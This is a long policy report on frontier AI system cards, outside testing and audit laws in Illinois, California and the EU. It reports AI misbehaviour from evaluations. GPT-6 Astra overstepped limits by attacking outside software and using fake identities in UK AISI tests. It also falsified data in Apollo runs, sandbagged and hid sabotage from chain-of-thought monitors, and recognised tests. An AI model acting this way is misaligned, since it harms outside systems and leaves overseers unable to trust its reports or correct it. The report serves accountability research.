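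In its third finding, which concerns AI research, Anthropic writes that its own measurements "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops models. It adds, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." Because "this determination" refers only to the finding on AI research, the outside support is limited to that finding. METR (2026) explains in its summary that it had access to the model for ten business days and ran five tasks. It did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

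A hurried reader could easily take more comfort than this evidence supports. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, names the outside evaluators METR and Frontier Design, and in the next sentence calls Opus 5.5 the company's strongest model yet on Anthropic's own alignment audit. The card also contains less flattering results. When run as an agent without the public product's safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared.

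Six weeks later, METR published a much deeper investigation of the pace of research. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August to October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate based on benchmark scores was 1.9 times. METR also estimated, with great uncertainty, that the use of AI explained about 80% of the acceleration.

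This doesn't clearly make the September sentence false. The sentence covers only acceleration that AI caused, and 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9 gives a pace of about 1.72. The acceleration must also be "sustained" on Anthropic's internal measures. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR counted models that Anthropic had not yet released. But METR's range includes values well above the line. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared the findings with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

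Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details would help other developers speed up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised a report on how Anthropic measures up to its own policy.

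### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI writes that "Astra is our first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability". It means that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's safety framework, this rating commits the company to safeguards even when only its own staff use the model. It lists stricter isolation, encryption of the saved model, monitoring of everything the model does with tools, and an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use. Before the release, OpenAI also announced that advanced cybersecurity work would at first be open only to a group of testers.

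A company's admission that its product is dangerous deserves some credence, because companies seldom exaggerate such dangers. But a "Critical" rating also advertises the model as very capable, so the company has some incentive to overstate the danger.

The sentence on monitoring is more clearly against OpenAI's interest: "GPT-6 Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol." Monitorability is how well a monitoring system can detect a model's misbehavior. OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Astra has more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose without being detected, the model succeeded. It could also sometimes hide sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely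 from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

OpenAI commits here to investigate the causes, look for other ways to monitor models, and keep monitorability as a goal of its research. These are commitments to make an effort, so a buyer could not hold OpenAI to any particular level of monitorability in the next model.

The finding also weakens another claim in the same card. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own engineers with both models and counted seriously misaligned actions. Astra received 34 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's is less revealing. The monitor may therefore have missed more of Astra's misaligned actions. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Astra also did better in tests that counted its actions directly, such as the one with the planted string.

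Astra had a perfect record on OpenAI's planted string, but the outside results are mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked open-source software outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes creating fake identities to win the trust of the software's developers. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked such software in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected, correctly, that the whole environment was simulated, and UK AISI does not yet know how far that suspicion explains the behaviour.

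### How much a run of failures can prove

Developers often support a reassuring claim by reporting that a model never succeeded at something dangerous, or never misbehaved. How much that proves depends first on the number of trials. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

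p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% |

A model that fails all 20 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of about one in seven, the 95% upper confidence bound. When there are no successes in n attempts and n is large, this bound is close to 3/n, which readers can easily calculate while reading a card. Even a low success rate may be a concern if an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

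Even the bound from 300 trials can mislead if elicitation is weak, because it applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose a tester gives a model a short prompt, no tools and ten minutes, and it fails all 300 trials. An attacker then gives it a search engine and a week, and it succeeds in 30% of attempts. Both results are correct, but another thousand failures with the short prompt would lower the bound without improving the estimate of the attacker's chances. Testing a model on one problem 300 times is also not equivalent to testing it on 300 different problems.

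Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tested Astra on a simulated research task. Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that false data would do, which puts the upper bound on its falsification rate with those prompts at 0.015%. When the explanation was removed and nothing else changed, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, which is more than ten times that bound.

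Models can also recognise tests. In Apollo's tests at the maximum reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. More trials would not fix this, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass every test it recognises.

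### The STREAM checklist

Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga, Samira Nedungadi and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests, in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, but most of it applies to cyber tests too. Put as questions for a reader, its six groups of criteria are:

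- **Threat.** Which capability does the test measure, and how would that capability lead to harm? What score would cause concern or rule it out? Does the developer print a sample question?
- **Construction.** How many questions are there, who wrote and checked the answers, and how did the developer score them? If people graded the results, did they agree? If a model did, who checked its grading?
- **Elicitation.** Which version of the model did the developer test, and how does it differ from the released one? Which safeguards were on? What tools, prompts and number of attempts did the model have?
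- **Performance.** What were the typical and best results, over how many runs, and with what uncertainty?
- **Baseline.** How well did people do on the same test, who were they, and how much time did they have? If there is no human comparison, why not?
- **Interpretation.** What does the developer conclude, and what result would have changed its mind? Did its staff disagree? How long did they have to consider the results before release?

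The last group is probably the most useful for a threshold such as CB-2, where many scores feed into one judgement. A developer that states in advance which result would change its mind can't easily explain that result away later. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could answer every question about a test that is easy and irrelevant.

### Measuring the quality of disclosure

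The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators. These cover how a company built its main model, the model itself, and its use after release. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues scored 13 companies. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

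For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathers evidence on each company from public documents and a questionnaire. Independent experts then grade the companies. The Winter 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on preparations for controlling AI more capable than people.

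System cards are rarer for products built on models than for the models themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published by Leon Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, covers 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Only four had their own system card.

Critics often object that such indices measure publication rather than safety. A company gets the same point on the Transparency Index for publishing a bad test result as for a good one. IBM scored 95 and Anthropic much lower, but this does not mean that IBM's models are safer than Anthropic's, which are far more capable. The Safety Index avoids part of this problem because its experts grade what companies do as well as what they publish. But the experts still depend largely on what companies reveal, and their grades also reflect their own views about which risks matter most. An index can also distort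 behaviour if companies publish whatever earns points with the least effort.

Defenders reply that outsiders can't measure safety directly, and that publication lets other people find mistakes. The Astra card supports their second point, since the doubt about its count of misaligned actions comes entirely from what OpenAI published. This reply justifies treating a low score as a warning that a company's claims are hard to check, but not treating a high score as evidence of safety. For someone choosing a model, the individual indicators are more useful than the total, because a point for disclosing energy use can offset a missing point for risk tests.

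### Late, thin and missing cards

Several companies released important models in 2025 without a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a card because the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card in August. Buyers and journalists formed their views of these models without a card to consult. California law now requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, but a developer could still argue that a release is too minor an update to need one.

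A developer can also publish a card on time but include little in it. In late 2025, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, which named several tests without giving the results. He found a few such omissions in Anthropic's card too.

Cards also change after publication. On 10 February 2026, several days after publishing the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic published its report on the model's sabotage risk and narrowed a commitment in the card from "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models". It said the new wording matched the original promise. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores nearly three weeks after release, because it had set up the tests wrongly, and removed a chart that it thought was confusing. Both companies list such changes at the front of the card, which is good practice.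 But a buyer who read the Astra card on release day saw the wrong health scores, and should keep a dated copy to show what OpenAI claimed when she made her decision.

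## Finding out whether outside verification is required

Anthropic and OpenAI both included outside evaluators' results in their September system cards. No US law obliged either company to invite those evaluators, and no US law stops either from leaving them out next time. Verification binds a developer only when a law compels it and the developer faces a consequence for avoiding or failing it. Five questions help a reader find out whether it does:

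1. Is there a legal duty, in force now, that covers this developer and this kind of claim?
2. Who chooses the checker, and who pays?
3. Against what criteria does the checker judge the developer?
4. Who sees the result?
5. What happens to the developer after a bad result?

The questions about duty and consequences determine whether verification is binding, and the other three affect how useful it is. A relying party may learn less from a compulsory audit by a friendly auditor using vague criteria than from a voluntary audit that the auditor does thoroughly and publishes in full.

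### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Illinois is the only state to have passed a law, SB 315, that requires frontier developers to undergo a safety audit. LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *IL SB0315* (2026), shows that the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. It lists no House amendments, so the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly should match the law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

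From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. A developer that qualifies as large after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. Pell, the invented developer with revenue of $700 million, would have to hire an auditor during 2028. The act sets no date for finishing the audit, so Pell's first report might not appear until 2029. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins.

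Pell chooses the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, such as the auditor owning shares in Pell, and Pell can't make any part of the fee depend on the findings. These rules still allow an auditor that hopes for next year's contract. The audit clause also doesn't require Pell to change auditors after a number of years or stop Pell from hiring the auditor's staff.

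The state doesn't approve auditors either. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with frontier model safety experts, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies have spent decades writing the standards, and frontier AI has no standards as settled as those. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

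The engrossed text of Illinois SB 315 limits the audit to compliance with one section, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal use and misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, although the auditor will see what the developer promises about incidents in its framework. Some summaries suggest a wider scope, including the law firm Cooley's client note *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), which describes an audit of compliance with the whole act.

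That section obliges a developer to follow its own framework, so the developer sets part of the standard it is audited against. If Pell has promised only to "consider external input where appropriate", the auditor can ask whether Pell considered any, but can't fail it for deciding against outside tests. The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor more to check. An auditor of Anthropic would have to ask whether the claim "does not cross CB-2" was materially misleading. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so the auditor could find full compliance even if the claim later proved wrong.

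Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. The act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected that the state might sometimes obtain one. However, the clause on audits gives the state no clear right to an unredacted report.

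A developer that has no audit faces a civil penalty, but the act sets no separate penalty for an unfavourable opinion and doesn't let the state take a model off the market because of one. However, the auditor must describe any material deviation from the law, and the attorney general could sue over the deviation itself. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in litigation. That risk creates much of the audit's pressure on developers to comply, but it also gives them a reason to redact heavily.

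### California: rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate the people who carry out AI audits. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, though readers could easily think so, especially from the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

SB 813 doesn't require anyone who develops or operates an AI system to undergo an audit or engage an independent verification organisation (IVO), as the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly states. IVO is a voluntary status that California's Government Operations Agency will give to auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. An applicant must describe its qualifications and methods, and the agency must consider its technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those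 companies market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example for misrepresenting something in an audit report or having poor cybersecurity.

A developer may still want an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An earlier version of the bill would have given developers much more protection. According to a digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

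The final wording leaves unclear whom an audit helps. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a client note, calls the wording's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit would seem just as relevant to the injured person's case if the auditor found a serious weakness and the developer ignored it. Developers can't count on the clause yet because the state hasn't identified the standards.

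Under AB 1405, the other law, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the agency. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs in order to comply with state law. A registered auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for what is being audited. It must keep its reports for at least ten years. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the registry and refer it to the attorney general, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements because their own board supervises them.

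The definition of a covered audit may leave out much of the work outside evaluators now do. A biosecurity group that measures how much a model knows about viruses may not be examining compliance with state law, so it might not need to register. A company could therefore advertise an "independent assessment" from an unregistered group in 2029 without breaking AB 1405.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought the agency's deadlines forward. The criteria for IVOs are now due by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and the registry by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. Mondaq's note gives both May and December 2027 for the registry, but Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) supports December. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029, and the order gives developers no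 new duty to hire an auditor.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, but the provider may use its own staff. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions.

A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. A small model such as Claude Haiku 5.5 might qualify, but a developer's most capable new model usually would not. A signatory can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones and failed to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. Because the developer runs the search and proposes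 the terms of access, it could fail to find an evaluator because its own terms were too restrictive.

The Code is voluntary, but it affects how a company proves that it obeys the AI Act, which is binding. Suppose Pell has signed the chapter but releases its model without outside evaluators, and neither exception applies. The European Commission can't fine Pell simply for departing from the Code. But Pell can no longer cite the Code as evidence that it evaluated the model properly, and has to convince the AI Office another way. If it fails, it has broken the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for that since August 2026. Meta, which refused to sign, could conceivably make its case without any outside evaluator.

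The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access, and can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. This verification is binding and the law is already in force, but it applies only to models the Commission decides to examine, and a provider can release a model without it.

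### What companies have promised

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a developer and can examine models and research before a release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

METR's work at Anthropic from August to October shows how much such access can reveal, and that the developer can keep the evidence from the public. A developer that invites evaluators can decide when they leave, and no law penalises the developer if the evaluators report something bad or if it never invites them back.

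Six companies joined the White House Accord of 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Accord is voluntary. On 3 December, after meeting with the companies, the White House announced target dates (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

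The deadline for hiring the auditor falls a month before the standards are due. This may help if the auditor comments on the drafts, but an auditor that helps write standards and then checks compliance with them is partly reviewing its own work. None of the announced milestones requires the companies to publish what the auditors find. By January, readers should at least be able to ask each company who its auditor is.

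Research on earlier promises gives reason for caution. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight commitments made to the Biden administration from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

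A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it would also have scored zero. Companies can sometimes reasonably stay silent about security, so 17% probably understates what they did. But a relying party gains little from a kept promise if the company doesn't disclose that it kept it.

Companies have also kept promises late. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the UK's institute pre-release access. By the end of that year, the UK and US institutes had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The promise at Seoul to publish safety frameworks also had a mixed outcome. Twenty companies eventually made that promise, but METR's later survey of such policies found that only twelve companies had one, including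 several of the largest.

A large developer can turn a pledge into a legal duty by writing it into its safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. If Anthropic's framework promised that embedded evaluators would examine every frontier model before release, and Anthropic then released one without that examination, California's attorney general could act. The same promise in an essay or a speech would not create this duty. Anthropic could still remove the promise from the framework, but it would have to publish its reasons. A company's framework is therefore the place to check how seriously it takes its pledge.

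### Does any US law in force require an audit?

US law already compels some frontier developers to be audited, so the common claim that it does not is wrong if taken literally. Alphabet (Google's owner) and Meta are listed companies, so accountants must audit their financial statements every year. An order from the Federal Trade Commission also requires Meta to have an independent assessor review its privacy programme. New York City has required bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023, and a frontier developer that used such a tool to hire people there could be covered as an employer.

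Laws on children's safety come closer to covering AI models. South Carolina's age-appropriate design law, which concerns online services that minors use, requires third-party audits, according to Cooley. A developer that offers a chatbot to the public may need to consider whether that law applies. California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Those companies could include frontier developers. New California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so this one is unlikely to be in force yet.

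None of these audits would show whether Mythos 5.1 crosses a biological-weapons threshold. The finding holds when limited to claims about catastrophic risk. As of 4 December 2026, no US law in force requires a frontier developer to have such claims independently audited. Cooley states that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires audits. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations under SB 53, and an audit is not among them. SB 813 expressly imposes no such duty, and the Illinois duty does not take effect for more than a year. The Frontier Act, which would add testing requirements to federal law, is still a bill in Congress.

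A customer, insurer or investor can still demand an audit by contract. The drug company in the opening example could make one a condition of its purchase, although a small buyer would have little chance of persuading Anthropic to agree.

| | Legal duty on the developer | Who chooses the checker | Criteria | Who sees the result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | From 2028 | Developer, with no financial interest either way | One section of the act, including the developer's own framework | State and public see a redacted report | No penalty for the opinion itself, but the state can sue over breaches |
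| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | None | Developer, if it wants one | Developer's choice | Public sees a summary of outsiders' involvement | Nothing specific |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None; auditors must register from 2029 | Developer | State law, or standards the agency identifies | Developer, and perhaps a court | May count in a lawsuit |
| EU Code, outside evaluation | None directly; signatories commit to it | Developer | The Code and the developer's own risk criteria | AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Developer must justify its decision to release |
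| EU AI Act, Commission's evaluation | Yes, if the Commission decides to evaluate | Commission | The Act | Commission | Required changes, withdrawal or a fine |
| Embedded evaluators | None | Developer | Whatever the developer and evaluators agree | Public sees what the developer doesn't redact | Damage to reputation |
| White House Accord | None | Developer | Company's internal standards | Board committee; no milestone for publication | No legal penalty |

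In every row except the Commission's, the developer chooses who checks it. Illinois requires an auditor, but the developer still picks the auditor.

### California's November recommendations

In his September order, Newsom also asked for advice on whether to go further. The Government Operations Agency consulted four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The governor's office released the recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

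CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California, reports that the state would license the auditors as IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers, so that companies no longer hired their own. A surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service.

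These ideas predate the recent incidents. In a 2019 paper on "regulatory markets", Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The November plan is close to that model, so Hadfield was advising on an approach she had supported for years.

If California adopted the whole plan, the answers to the five questions would be very different. The law would compel verification, and the state would write the criteria and might also choose the checker. For now these are only recommendations, and legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", a phrase that doesn't mention audits.

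### The case for compulsory verification

An Illinois audit might not have prevented the 2026 incidents that supporters cite, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face and attacked other outside systems during tests. An auditor who visited once a year and checked Pell's documents might never see a badly isolated test that ran for a few days. The incidents are a better argument for California's plan, under which verification would continue during training and development, when companies run such tests.

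The argument from conflicts of interest is stronger. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, CalMatters reported. These admissions are more credible because the people making them benefit from access to developers.

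But requiring an audit doesn't remove this conflict if the developer still picks the auditor. Suppose Pell has a weakness that each of three auditors would report with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. If the state assigns one at random, the public has a 60% chance of hearing about the weakness. If Pell can find out beforehand which auditors would report it and choose one that wouldn't, the public hears about it only when all three would report it, and the chance falls to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The numbers are invented, and Pell would rarely know so much in advance, but even some knowledge would lower the chance of disclosure.

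Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to the bond market before 2008, when bond sellers could effectively shop for a rating. She wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. A pool would stop a developer from cutting off an evaluator's income after a bad report. But the developer could still refuse that evaluator access unless someone else decided which evaluator to assign. Having the state assign evaluators deals with both problems, so it is odd that California's panel treated this only as something to consider.

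### The case against

Few auditors are available to meet an audit requirement. In guidelines for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, Matt O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that evaluating AI properly takes experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, as well as people who can examine the incentives inside a company. Few organisations have all of them. If ten developers need an auditor in the same year, some may get trained auditors who know little about frontier models. Strict independence rules reduce the supply further, because many people with the right experience got it at the companies they would be auditing.

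This is a good reason to introduce the duty gradually, as Illinois did by allowing about 18 months from signature to the first audits. It is a weaker reason to have no duty, because firms are unlikely to train many auditors as long as developers can decline to hire them.

Cost matters more under some rules than others. Illinois covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, which should be able to afford an annual audit. California's panel wants baseline standards for all AI companies, and continuous verification under those standards could be a heavy burden for a small one. The proposed surcharge would add to the cost. It would also tax the activity that the state wants to encourage, although it would make little difference to a large developer that had to be audited anyway.

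Confidentiality is a more difficult problem. An auditor who examines biological tests or unreleased models learns things that attackers and competitors would like to know. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but they make the auditor's work slower and harder for anyone else to check. Siegel-Singh would like evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work, which is hardly possible if auditors can't take their notes with them.

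O'Shaughnessy also argues that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because a law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will use voluntary tests as a show to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both can be right. The threat of a penalty might make a company that wanted serious scrutiny more defensive, but a legal requirement would at least force a company that wanted none to let an auditor in. Legislators who worry most about careless developers should give more weight to Bauer-Kahan's point.

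Developers also want one national rule. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as a route to one, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". But these laws differ on audits. If California adds its own licensed auditors and state standards, Pell could need one audit for Illinois and another for California. SB 813 is meant to limit such duplication by directing the agency to accept existing audits that meet its requirements.

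MLex (2026) reported that Newsom and the large AI companies were asking Congress for national standards in September, but that federal legislation had stalled. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. If Congress overrode those laws before 2028, the Illinois audit requirement could end before anyone had carried out an audit.

If a federal regime exists alongside Illinois's own, the state's act allows developers to follow the federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. California and New York set no such condition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House Accord would probably not qualify, because it asks companies to hire an auditor but doesn't require them to.

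## Arranging outside tests of a model

The law rarely requires developers to allow outside testing, so for most outside tests the developer and the tester negotiate what the tester will examine, what it can see, how long it has and what it may publish. These terms largely determine how informative the scores are, so a reader who finds "external testing" in a system card should look for the terms before the scores.

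### Who does the testing

UK AISI, the British government's testing body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model from a developer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, also tests models under voluntary agreements. Since 2025 its work has focused on national security, including hidden backdoors in systems from adversary countries.

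Private testers such as METR and Apollo Research depend entirely on contracts and goodwill. So does Irregular, a security company that tests hacking ability.

Only the EU gives outsiders a firmer legal position. The European Commission can evaluate models itself, and since 1 June 2026 the EU has also had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The panel can issue an alert about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then investigate. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

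### Contract and scope

Pell, the fictional developer, wants an outside test of the update it plans for March 2027. The contract has to cover confidentiality, security, payment and what happens if either side withdraws.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the companies developing them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR let any company withdraw without public notice until the company approved the use of its non-public information. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors, but readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and left after seeing its results. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

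The next step is to set the scope of the test. Testers can quickly give a firm answer to a narrow question, such as whether the model can help a novice make a known pathogen. But a narrow scope lets Pell leave out the subject where it expects bad results. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing a list of what they were not allowed to examine.

The developer's reason for using an outside tester also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three purposes: confirming that the developer's own tests were sound, testing its claims with independent methods, and adding to its skills and staff. A tester hired only for the third purpose may do excellent work without checking any claim, yet the developer can describe all three kinds of work as outside testing in a system card.

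### Access and safeguards

Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access, taken from earlier work by Jacob Charnock and others. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's workings, such as the probabilities behind each word or the raw chain of thought, and may let the tester fine-tune the model. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the developer's internal findings. These levels describe only what a tester can see and do, and are separate from the assurance levels in the next section, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies.

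Black-box access through the API that paying customers use costs Pell almost nothing to provide. But if the model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered. A tester who can fine-tune the model can find out by training away the refusals. A tester who can read the raw chain of thought can check for signs that the model treated the question as a possible test.

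Pell must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on during testing. Tests with safeguards on measure the product that customers get, while tests with them off measure what an attacker could do after defeating them or stealing the weights. Testing both ways takes longer, and removing the safeguards gives an outsider access to a more dangerous model.

### Why developers limit access

RUSI's paper includes a matrix of what could go wrong with each kind of access. The matrix was developed in three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies. The paper rates a danger "high" if the access is a main route to it and an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" if the access makes the danger meaningfully worse, and "low" if the access contributes only indirectly.

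| What the tester can reach | Dangers rated high |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Getting past the safeguards |
| Model internals, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Model internals, to change | Tampering with the model; getting past the safeguards; use of the model to cause harm; access that continues after the contract |
| System settings | None |
| Training data | Rebuilding the model's capabilities; accidental exposure |
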